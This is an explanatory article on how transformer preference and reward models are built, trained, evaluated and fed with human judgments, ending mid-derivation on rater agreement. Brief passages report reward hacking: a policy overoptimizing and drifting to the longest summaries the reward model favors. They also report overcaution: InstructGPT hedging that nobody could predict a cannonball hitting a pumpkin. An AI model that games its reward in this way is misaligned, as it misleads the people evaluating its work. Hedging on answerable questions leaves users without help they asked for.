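# Transformer models that predict human preferences and evaluations

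## What a preference model is and what it is used for

A preference model is a neural network that predicts which of several things people will prefer, or how they will rate them. It is trained on comparisons, each of which records a prompt, two responses and the response that a human rater chose. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert gives an example about the capital of France. Response A is "Paris." Response B is "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." The rater picks B. Neither response is wrong, and a rater in a hurry might well have picked A.

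A model that predicts this choice usually takes in the prompt and one response as text and outputs a score. It scores the other response the same way, and the higher score marks the predicted winner. The page for Qwen's *WorldPM-72B*, a preference model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives an example in which the prompt asks for tips for better sleep. The first answer recommends a regular bedtime, no screens in the last hour before bed and a cool, dark room. The second suggests, in lower-case slang, going to bed earlier or taking some pills. The model scores them 0.63 and −1.64. Only the difference between the scores is meaningful. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts this difference of 2.27 into a probability of about 91% that the first answer would be chosen.

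### Transformers, pretraining and test loss

Current preference models are mostly transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of perhaps several thousand numbers) and revises these vectors through a stack of layers. The step that lets tokens affect one another is attention. From each token's vector the layer computes three new ones, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and then gives token $i$ a weighted sum of values:

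$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weight $a_{ij}$ is large when the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$, so the vector for "she" can draw on a name twenty words earlier. In the usual language-model design, a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Qwen's model, describes the standard construction, in which builders replace the layer that predicts words with one that maps the last token's final internal state to a single score.

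The network's weights are its adjustable numbers, which start out random. WorldPM-72B has 72 billion of them. Pretraining sets the weights by having the network predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting base model produces text like the text it was trained on. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base model Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to governors, gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which went through further training, answers in two sentences and stops. That further training is called fine-tuning, a much shorter stage that uses chosen examples. Fine-tuning also turns a base model into a preference model, which learns from comparisons to predict the rater's choice.

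To check whether the training worked, builders hold some comparisons back from training and compute the test loss, which is the model's average penalty on them. The penalty for a single comparison is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69. In the sleep example, the penalty would be 0.10 if the rater chose the tidy answer and 2.4 if the rater chose the slang, so a confident mistake brings a large penalty.

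A scaling law is a fitted formula for how performance, often test loss, changes with model size, the amount of data or the amount of computation. The common form is a power law, $L(x) = (c/x)^{\alpha}$, with $c$ and $\alpha$ set by the fit. Each doubling of $x$ multiplies the loss by $2^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha = 0.1$, doubling the number of comparisons cuts the loss by about 7%, whether from ten thousand to twenty thousand or from ten million to twenty million. Kaplan and colleagues established such laws for next-token prediction in 2020, and Wang and colleagues looked for them in preference modeling.

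### Why builders turned to language models

Early preference models were small, and people designed much of their content by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes earlier models that computed a score as a weighted sum of hand-coded features. The paper's own model for simulated robots did not use hand-coded features, but it had only two layers of 64 units each. This was enough because the input already consisted of measurements such as positions and velocities, and the quality of a gait depends fairly directly on these.

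No comparable list of measurements exists for a good paragraph. In summarization, the standard substitute was ROUGE, a metric that counts the word sequences a summary shares with a human-written reference. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with the choices of raters at OpenAI. ROUGE matched those choices about 57% of the time on summaries from ordinary fine-tuned models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the paper's better models. The paper also tested its preference models on reference summaries edited to reverse the roles of the people in them, which leaves most of the words in place. The larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, picked the unaltered summary 97.2% of the time. Counting shared words helps very little with this test, which requires working out who did what to whom. A base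 model has learned much of that skill before it is trained on any comparisons.

Pretraining alone does not teach a network what readers want from a summary, even though it teaches the network what sentences mean and how likely they are. Stiennon and colleagues used a language model's own probability for each summary to predict which one people would prefer. On pairs of summaries from their better models, these predictions agreed with raters half the time or less, compared with 62% for models fine-tuned on comparisons.

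### What the predictions are for

The best-known use of a preference model is to train other models. The preference model is then called a reward model, and the model that produces the responses is called the policy. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Human raters could not score as many answers as this training requires. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, one training run used a million episodes, each with a new summary to score, while the whole released dataset has about 65,000 comparisons. The algorithm also penalizes the policy for drifting far from its starting point, because optimizing too hard for the predicted scores makes the summaries worse, a problem called overoptimization.

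Best-of-N sampling provides some of the same benefit without training the policy. The policy samples N responses to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This shifts computation from training to use, since every answer requires N attempts. Wang and colleagues used best-of-N instead of reinforcement learning in their tests, citing its stability.

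Builders also use the scores for automatic evaluation, instead of recruiting a new panel of raters. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used reward-model scores to choose between versions of a model. They also used them to choose a prompt for the older GPT-3. Two authors each spent an hour looking for the text that would best prompt it to follow instructions, and the team chose the text with the highest score.

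Recommendation and search systems are older kinds of preference model. Stiennon and colleagues trace their approach to "learning to rank", which researchers had applied to search results using clicks as evidence of preference. A recommender predicts what a user will pick and puts that item near the top. But people click on things they later regret, and Stiennon and colleagues cite click-bait on YouTube as an example of a simple metric that poorly reflects what the designer intended.

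Sometimes the user of a preference model wants the forecast itself. An editor, for example, may want to know which of two headlines readers will like before showing them either. For this use, the model needs to be accurate about people whose judgments it was not trained on. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by splitting their raters into five groups, training on four and predicting the judgments of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% on raters whose judgments were in the training data. The drop is small, but all the raters worked on the same project under the same written instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate the model would be for the general public.

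### From robot clips to chat assistants

Researchers were fitting scores to paired comparisons long before deep learning. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the approach at a larger scale. Their raters watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices while training the policy against it, and sent new clips from the policy back to the raters. On the robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 900 comparisons, which the researchers provided themselves in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a behavior with no obvious reward formula. Collecting comparisons throughout training was important because, when the researchers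 gathered them all at the start, a Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score, which led to extremely long volleys.

Stiennon and colleagues applied this method to large transformers in their 2020 work on summarization and argued that it was worthwhile. Some earlier experiments had used it on smaller models, but the raters liked summaries that the researchers thought mediocre. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters closely and monitored agreement throughout. Raters then preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries.

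InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022) extended the method from one task to the varied prompts that customers submitted. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for fine-tuning. They then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from these comparisons and supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. The release of ChatGPT at the end of that year made the technique widely known.

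In 2026, builders use preference models alongside automatic checks of correctness. If a mathematics problem has a known answer or a program has tests to pass, they can reward the policy for correct output without a preference model. In Lambert's account, preferences are for cases with no right answer, such as which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. The two kinds of case overlap, since a correct solution can still have an unreadable explanation. Companies continue to invest in preference data and models. Wang and colleagues added their model to Qwen's training pipeline and measured gains of 4% to 8% on in-house evaluations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of human comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA, covers coding, science and several languages, and its Hugging Face page lists an NVIDIA reward model with 235 billion parameters among the models derived from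 it. Lambert reports that Arena, a company that grew out of a public site for comparing chatbots, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026. How much the leading closed laboratories rely on human preferences is harder to tell, because they publish little about their data.

### One person, most raters, or what is good

The word "preference" can refer to what one person will say, what most raters will say, or what is good. A model can predict one of these well and another badly.

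Some large datasets record individual people's choices. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* has 128,287 items in which a person wrote a prompt, read two replies, and then chose one, declared a tie or rejected both. These people knew what they wanted, but a paid rater has to guess, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that a rater who sees only the prompt may misread what its writer intended. Paid raters also disagree with each other. In one record that NVIDIA displays from its HelpSteer3 data, a rater scored a pair of answers −1, explaining that the first was "slightly better", while the overall score for the pair was −2. A model of that rater should predict −1, while a model of the panel should predict −2. A model whose only input is the text cannot do both, because it gives the same prediction for everyone.

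A preference model trained on pooled judgments learns to estimate the share of raters who would choose each response. Suppose 73 of every 100 raters would choose response A, and the model gives A a probability of $p$. The expected penalty, $-0.73 \ln p - 0.27 \ln(1-p)$, is lowest at $p = 0.73$, the share of raters who favor A. Even a model that always predicts the majority's choice will therefore often be wrong about an individual rater. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every comparison divided the raters in the same proportion, that figure would imply splits of about 84 to 16, and a model that always chose the majority's answer would match a single rater 84% of the time. If the raters were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly divided on the rest, the same model would match a single rater only 73% of the time. Their reward models'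 accuracy of 72.4% could therefore be close to the best possible or more than ten points below it, and the agreement rate alone is not enough to tell which.

Predicting what raters prefer is not the same as measuring quality. OpenAI noted in 2020 that the method can optimize for a behavior that somebody has defined, but does not determine which behavior to want. For example, the raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policy drifted to the longest ones allowed. After a correction for length, its win rate against human-written summaries fell from 70% to 65%. Whether the extra length was a fault depends on what the summary is for. The reward model, however, also favored length more than people did. Stiennon and colleagues found that when an edit improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time and the model only 62.6%. More or better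 data could in principle fix this error in predicting the raters' preferences, but no amount of data about the raters would reveal a fault in their taste.

Raters' preferences also depend on the instructions they are given. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. They also asked raters to favor epistemic humility, which they suspect is why InstructGPT hedged so much. For example, when asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

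Some questions have answers that a builder can check without relying on a rater. Builders can use these questions to measure how well a preference model tracks correctness. Wang and colleagues separated these tests from tests of taste. With more training data, their larger models' loss fell on many of the checkable questions, but they found no clear trend on the tests of taste.

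## Turning a language model into a predictor of judgments

In a base model, the last layer takes the final vector at each position and produces one number for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these numbers into probabilities for the next token. To make a preference model, the builder replaces this layer with a scalar head, which produces a single number:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

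Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $h(x,y)$ is the transformer's final vector at the last token. The head is a list of weights $w$, one for each number in the vector, and a constant $b$. If the vector has 2,048 numbers, the head adds 2,049 adjustable numbers to a network that already has billions. Training usually adjusts the whole network along with the head.

The model needs its input in a consistent format. Qwen's example code for WorldPM-72B wraps the prompt and response in the markers that chat models use to separate speakers. It includes an empty system message, where a developer would normally put standing instructions. This message was also empty during training so that the model would have no preset preferences. The model computes the score from the vector at an end-of-text marker.

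### The probability and the loss

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a positive strength $p$, and option $i$ beats option $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. An option of strength 3 beats an option of strength 1 three times in four. A network's output can be negative, so builders use $e^r$ as the strength. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_1}$ then gives the form that appears in most papers:

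$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

The two answers about sleep, which scored 0.63 and −1.64, have strengths of 1.88 and 0.19, and 1.88/(1.88 + 0.19) is about 0.91.

The training loss for one comparison is $-\ln P$, the same penalty as in the test loss. If $r_w$ is the score of the chosen response and $r_l$ the score of the rejected one, the loss equals $-\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l)$. For the sleep answers, it is 0.10 or 2.37, depending on which one the rater chose. Minimizing the average loss means finding the network weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

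In each training step, the network scores both responses with the same weights, and the algorithm computes the loss from the difference between the scores, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The adjustment is stronger the more wrong the model was, because the slope of the loss with respect to $r_w - r_l$ is $-(1-P)$. For the sleep answers, a rater who agreed with the model would push the scores apart with a strength of 0.09, while one who disagreed would push them together with a strength of 0.91, about ten times as much. Surprising comparisons therefore have the most influence on training, including some that are surprising only because a rater clicked the wrong button.

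Lambert reports that builders usually go through the comparisons only once, since repeated passes lead to overfitting, where a model memorizes its training data instead of learning a general pattern. Comparisons from the same ranking can also cause overfitting because they share a prompt. When the InstructGPT team treated them as unrelated examples, the model overfitted, so the team put all the comparisons for a prompt into the same training batch and divided their total loss by the number of pairs. A builder can also train on a whole ranking without splitting it into pairs, using the Plackett–Luce model, as the early Starling reward models did. This model multiplies the probability that the top response beats all the others by the probability that the second beats all those below it, and so on down the list. With two responses, it reduces to Bradley–Terry.

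Some raters also record how much better the chosen response is, but the basic loss ignores this. Meta's Llama 2 developers subtracted a margin $m$ from the score difference, with a larger $m$ for stronger preferences, giving the loss $-\ln\sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$. With a margin of 1, the loss for the sleep answers rises from 0.10 to 0.25, so training pushes their scores further apart. Lambert notes that the developers dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements as they scaled up. None of the many modifications to the loss has become standard.

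### What a score of 0.63 means

A score of 0.63 has no meaning on its own. Suppose the model added 5 to the score of every answer to the question about sleep. The two answers would score 5.63 and 3.36, but the difference would still be 2.27 and the probability 0.91. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged. Each comparison in the training data is between responses to the same prompt, so the data cannot determine this amount, and the overall level of the network's scores for each prompt is a by-product of training.

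A builder therefore cannot conclude that an answer about sleep scoring 0.63 is better than a poem scoring 0.2, or that every response scoring below zero should be discarded. This limitation does not affect best-of-N sampling, because all the candidates answer the same prompt. Nor does it affect GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Wang and colleagues used, because GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each response's score.

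The difference between two scores sets the predicted odds, and each additional point multiplies those odds by $e$, or about 2.7. Doubling every score would leave the rankings unchanged but raise the probability in the sleep example from 0.91 to 0.99. That would be overconfident if only 91% of raters preferred the tidy answer. Zhao therefore recommends checking a model's calibration (whether its probabilities match observed frequencies) as well as its accuracy on held-out pairs.

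### Reading both responses together

A model that scores responses separately never sees one beside the other. The alternative is to put the prompt and both responses into one text and train the model to predict the winner. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, describe two versions. One joins the three texts with separators and adds a classification head. The other tells the model that it is an expert rater of summaries and asks it to output 1 or 2. In either version, attention can connect a claim in one response to a contradictory claim in the other. (A model can also read a reference answer alongside the response, as the POLAR reward models do.)

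Joint reading requires many model runs when there are many candidates. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 runs, while scoring them separately takes 16. The order of the responses can also change the verdict, because a transformer treats earlier and later text differently. Shuffling the order during training reduces this effect, but Zhang and colleagues describe the outputs as still highly asymmetric. Running both orders and averaging the results removes the effect but doubles the computation. Joint reading therefore makes more sense for choosing between two finalists than for sorting a large batch of samples.

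### Separate qualities and distributions of ratings

A comparison records what the rater chose but not why. In Zhao's example, a rater comparing two answers to a medical question prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that leaves out an important caveat. The choice does not show how much the rater values caution or brevity, or which of two longer answers they would pick.

If raters grade each quality separately, the head can have one output per quality. The HelpSteer2 dataset, for instance, has ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. ArmoRM, a reward model with this design, combines its separate scores into a total. A builder who later decides that answers are too long can change the weight on verbosity without training the model again. However, raters have more work to do, because they grade several qualities instead of making one choice. The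 total also has the same limits as any other single score. The design is worth the extra work if the builder expects to change the weights or has to explain why a response scored badly.

Averages can hide disagreement about a single quality too. If half the raters give a summary 2 out of 7 and the other half give it 6, the average is 4, a rating that nobody chose. A head with one output for each possible rating can instead predict 50% for 2 and 50% for 6.

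*Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala et al., 2025) compared two kinds of output on summaries that people had rated from 1 to 7. The model that predicted a single number had a mean squared error of 2.63, compared with 3.24 for the model that predicted a probability for each rating. But the second model predicted the exact rating more often, 22.9% of the time against 19.5%. Its lead in exact matches was larger on HelpSteer2's five-point scale, at 41.6% to 29.1%.

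Exact matches can be misleading, however. In another of the HelpSteer2 tests, a model that predicted probabilities matched the human rating 41.9% of the time, but the correlation between its predictions and the human ratings was only 0.02, so it gave almost no information about which responses people rated higher. A model that gave every response the most common rating could match about as often. Predicting a distribution is useful when the builder needs the spread of ratings, such as the share of readers who will strongly dislike an article, but for ranking responses it can be worse than predicting a single score.

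### Correcting an existing judge

The models in these tests were small regressions on top of a generative judge, a language model that writes its verdict as text. Sahoo and colleagues left the judge's weights frozen. The judge wrote a rationale and a score $b$ for each response, and the researchers took a vector $\phi$ representing the rationale from the judge's final layer. They then used human ratings to fit a linear formula:

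$$\text{predicted rating} = \theta \cdot \phi + \theta_b\, b + c$$

The formula returns the judge's original score when $\theta = 0$, $\theta_b = 1$ and $c = 0$, so the regression can use that score unchanged if the rationale does not help.

The method needs little human data. With 859 rated summaries, the regression cut the mean squared error of Prometheus, an open model trained for judging, from 6.35 to 2.63. Fine-tuning Prometheus on the same ratings reached only 3.62 and took about ten times as long. Most of the gain seems to come from correcting how the judge uses the scale, since the correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.317 to 0.323. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the error also fell, but the correlation dropped from 0.277 to 0.225. An uncorrected Llama judge with 70 billion parameters had a much larger error than either regression but a correlation of 0.448, so it was better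 at telling good summaries from bad ones.

For pairwise choices, the researchers used the same inputs to predict the probability that a response wins. The table shows how often each method built on Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the labels in two datasets.

| Method | Offset Bias | Nectar |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge scores each response separately | 61.5% | 64.2% |
| Judge reads both responses together | 53.1% | 71.0% |
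| Regression on the two separate verdicts | 80.0% | 63.5% |
| Regression on the joint verdict | 63.6% | 69.4% |
| Fine-tuned judge | 72.3% | 77.0% |

Offset Bias pairs a good answer with a fluent one that contains a serious flaw. Judging the responses separately worked better there, perhaps because comparing them side by side draws attention to surface polish. In Nectar, where the labels come from GPT-4's rankings of seven responses, judging them together worked better. Regression made the Nectar results slightly worse, even though it could fall back on the judge's score. Fine-tuning did best on Nectar, where it had 8,390 training examples instead of 680. Neither dataset's labels are human choices, so these results are weaker evidence about human preferences than the results on ratings.

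Regression is most attractive when a builder already has a reasonably good judge and a few hundred human ratings but no budget for fine-tuning. Computing the rationale's vector adds about 25% to the time the judge takes to write the rationale. The vector can also come from a different model, which is useful when the judge's internal states are inaccessible.

### Probing a frozen model

Researchers can also skip the written verdict and read a preference directly from the model's internal states. They do this with a probe, a small classifier trained on these states while the model stays frozen. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) applied probes to Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped transformer that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The data came from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic collection of conversations in which a person chose between two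 final replies. Kirin averaged the states over the last 384 tokens of each conversation, trained the probes on 32,000 pairs and tested them on another 8,000.

A linear probe picked the preferred reply 61.5% of the time. A small nonlinear network that scored each reply separately reached 64.9%. Always picking the longer reply was right 51.8% of the time, so the probes detected more than length, but they didn't beat that baseline by a wide margin.

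These figures, published in November 2026, replace much higher ones from the paper's first version, which reported 95.2% for a nonlinear evaluator and 84.5% for a linear probe. Neither earlier figure holds. The evaluator's test always put the preferred reply first, and the evaluator had learned to favor whichever reply came first. When Kirin reran that test, the evaluator was 94.9% accurate with the preferred reply first and 19.2% accurate with it second. Averaging its scores over both orders gives an accuracy of 64.7%.

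The linear probe's 84.5% had a different cause. Each pair had produced two examples, the difference between the replies' vectors and the negative of that difference. A random split put many of these examples in the training set and their negatives in the test set, so the probe was tested on pairs it had already seen. The second version of the paper fixed this but introduced an error that lowered the score. It shortened long conversations by cutting off the end, which is the only part where the two replies differ. This left 615 of the 8,000 test pairs with identical inputs. These pairs counted as errors, as did 34 whose texts were identical to begin with, and the probe's accuracy was 56.5%. Anyone who builds a preference model can make the same three mistakes, which are all easy to check for.

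The first version had also argued that the model represents preference as a comparison between replies rather than as a property of each reply. A linear probe cannot settle this, because $w \cdot (h_A - h_B)$ equals $w \cdot h_A - w \cdot h_B$, so comparing the replies is the same as scoring each one and subtracting, as a scalar head does. Kirin therefore trained a nonlinear network that read both replies together. It reached 65.6%, 0.7 points more than the network that scored them separately (95% confidence interval 0.0 to 1.4). Under a rule Kirin had fixed in advance, this result counts as unresolved. Neither of two secondary comparisons showed a lead of more than one point.

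Probes take little compute to train, and they are a good way to find out what a model already represents. These results all come from one family of models and one noisy dataset, but they give little reason to use a frozen model when accuracy matters and the builder has the resources to train the whole network.

### Cycles

A single score per response forces all the responses into one ranking. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C. A Bradley–Terry model minimizes its loss here by giving all three the same score and predicting 50% for each pair. Its loss is then 0.69, while a model that correctly predicted 70% would have a loss of 0.61.

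The constraint also applies when there is no cycle. If 80% of raters prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the odds are 4 to 1 each time. Bradley–Terry multiplies them to get 16 to 1, so it predicts that 94% will prefer A to C. If the real figure is 85%, no set of scores fits all three comparisons exactly.

Cycles can arise even if every rater is consistent. If three raters rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, built a model on this principle, in which a vote among several one-dimensional rankings decides each pair. With three rankings, it can represent any set of probabilities for three options. According to *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), one person's choices can also form a cycle when the options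 have several aspects and different aspects decide different comparisons. A reader might choose one answer over another for its accuracy, then pick a third over the first because it is easier to follow.

It is unclear how often people's choices form cycles. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) cites several studies that found such cycles and others that dispute how common they are.

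A joint reader can represent cycles because it predicts each pair independently. Zhang and colleagues developed a cheaper method, the General Preference embedding Model. It still reads each response separately, but its head outputs a vector, called a preference embedding, instead of a single score. In the simplest case the vector has two numbers. If response $i$ has the vector $(a_i, b_i)$ and response $j$ has $(a_j, b_j)$, then

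$$s(i \succ j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j, \qquad P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(s(i \succ j)\big)$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of $s$, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and the order of presentation has no effect. For vectors of length 1, $s$ is the sine of the counterclockwise angle from $i$ to $j$, so a response beats those less than half a turn counterclockwise from it.

If A is at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, then B is 120° ahead of A, C is 120° ahead of B, and A is 120° ahead of C. The sine of 120° is 0.87, and $\sigma(0.87)$ is 0.70, so the model predicts a 70% probability for each preference in the cycle. To allow stronger preferences, the full model multiplies $s$ by a factor that it computes from the prompt. A factor of 3 would raise the probabilities to 93%.

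Bradley–Terry is a special case of this model. If every response has a vector of the form $(r, 1)$, then $s(i \succ j)$ is just $r_i - r_j$. These vectors end on a straight line that passes to one side of the origin, so they cannot circle the origin, as a cycle of preferences would require. Longer vectors contain several pairs of numbers, and $s$ is the sum over the pairs. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with $2k$ numbers can represent any pattern of preferences among $k$ responses. The transformer still reads each response only once, and the remaining arithmetic takes very little time.

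To test the model on cycles, the researchers built four datasets from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-written ratings of responses on several criteria. They switched criteria between comparisons, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beat C on helpfulness. The embedding model predicted 100% of these preferences correctly, while Bradley–Terry models predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. The paper's abstract describes the Bradley–Terry results as similar to random guessing, which is accurate for only one of the four datasets. Any strict ranking of three responses gets two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so a Bradley–Terry model could have scored up to 67%. The test shows that the embedding model can represent cycles, but not that cycles are common in human judgments. Each dataset had only 216 to 363 instances, and the researchers measured accuracy on the same datasets they used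 for training, though with different pairs.

The model also did better on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. With a base model of 2 billion parameters, its average score was 82.3%, against 74.9% for Bradley–Terry. With 8 billion parameters, the gap was much smaller (91.9% to 90.6%). Cyclic preferences are unlikely to explain either gain, because RewardBench tests whether a model prefers a good response to a bad one, a preference that a single score can express. The larger vectors may instead make the small model easier to train.

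Representing a cycle does not determine which response to choose. Zhang and colleagues rate each response by its average $s$ against the others. In the example above, A, B and C all average zero, so they tie, just as they would if they had equal scores.

The researchers also trained policies against both kinds of preference model, embedding and Bradley–Terry, using two model sizes and two training algorithms. They evaluated the policies with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-turbo is the judge. After three rounds of training, the policies trained with embeddings had higher win rates in all four combinations of size and algorithm. Their responses were also longer, and after AlpacaEval's correction for length, their win rates were lower in all four. In one combination with the smaller size, for example, the win rates were 48.3% with embeddings and 44.2% with Bradley–Terry before the correction,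 and 37.7% and 42.2% after it.

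## Gathering and cleaning human judgments

Preference models learn from judgments that builders collect from five main sources: paid raters, experts, visitors to public chat arenas, users' replies in ordinary conversations, and other language models. (Votes on forum posts are also plentiful, but builders use them mainly for preference pretraining.) The sources differ in price, volume and the errors they introduce.

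### Paid raters and experts

Paid raters judge pairs the builder chooses, following the builder's instructions. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) put the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 a pair and the time at ten seconds to five minutes. Builders usually screen raters first. *HREF* (2024), a test of instruction following, gave 50 candidates ten pairs, each with an obvious winner, required at least nine correct answers and hired 16 people at $16 an hour.

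Screening removes careless raters but leaves much disagreement. In HREF, each rater's agreement with the others averaged 67.0%. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters without a screening test, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group.

Some tasks need specialists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* used more than 6,400 raters and required a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code, and fluency for other languages. Specialist judgments can be inexpensive individually. For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) paid professional designers about $90 an hour to compare AI-generated designs. Designers in one group each made 1,920 comparisons in about 13 hours, at a cost of about $0.61 per comparison. That is within the range Liu and colleagues give for text, probably because people can take in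 a picture quickly. But five designers judged every pair, so each pair cost about $3.

Collecting enough expert votes is a bigger problem. *SciArena* (2025) asks researchers to compare answers about scientific literature. It started with 102 researchers and collected 20,832 votes, about a sixth as many as the Arena 140K dataset has from the general public.

Paid judgments also depend on who manages the raters. In HelpSteer3, raters from one vendor mostly called the winning answer "better", while raters from another, who handled the multilingual prompts, clustered around "slightly better". The HelpSteer3 paper suggests that the vendors may have trained their raters differently, although easier multilingual prompts could also explain the gap. A model trained on preference strength may therefore partly learn differences between vendors.

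### Public chat arenas

Visitors to a chat arena write their own prompts and judge the answers without knowing which models produced them. The builder pays to run the models but not for the votes. However, *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that the data cover only people who use the site and choose to vote.

Some voters don't read the answers before voting. *RSI Arena* (2026), which ran for four days at a research conference and online, discarded votes from people who had not had time to read both answers, along with other noisy votes. It kept 1,291 of 1,685 ordinary votes. Careful votes can be about as reliable as experts' judgments. For *BigCodeArena* (2025), where visitors can run model-written code, two experienced programmers judged 470 sessions again. They agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other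 83.2% of the time.

Voters' standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. Individual voters also cast a larger share of these votes over time, so changes in who voted cannot fully explain the rise. In 2024, though, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

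Choices between two answers are therefore safer to pool across months than verdicts on whether an answer is acceptable. A builder who needs the verdicts can correct them by estimating each month's shift from votes on other models. Chen and colleagues did this and cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### Users' replies and labels from models

Chatbot users reveal some of their judgments without voting, for example by pointing out a mistake, thanking the assistant or copying the answer into a document. These signals require no extra effort from anyone, and companies that run chatbots have huge numbers of them, though *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) notes that few open datasets of such conversations exist. The signals are also ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of copying, which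 is common after a satisfying factual answer but rare in casual chat, however good the reply. If a user doesn't copy an answer, that is therefore weak evidence that the answer was bad.

Language models can label pairs faster than people can. In a sample budget, Liu and colleagues assume, without measuring, that a label costs $0.05 from a model and $0.50 from a person. A model trained on these labels also learns the labeling model's faults. GPT-4, which labeled the UltraFeedback and Nectar datasets, tends to favor its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it, according to HelpSteer3-Preference.

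Liu and colleagues checked several labeling methods against their human-verified labels. Language models alone matched 75% of the labels on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones. People without language models matched 81% and 76%. The verified labels came from people who could consult language models, so this comparison may understate how well unaided people label.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

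Even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice cannot always match a single rater, because raters disagree. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so such a predictor would match a single rater at most 73% to 84% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread across comparisons. The same calculation gives a range for any agreement rate.

Suppose raters come independently from one population and must choose one of two responses. On a given comparison, let $d$ be the majority's lead, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous choice. The majority's share is then $(1+d)/2$, and this is also the probability that a perfect predictor of the majority matches one rater. Two raters agree if both side with the majority or both with the minority:

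$$\left(\frac{1+d}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{1-d}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{1+d^2}{2}$$

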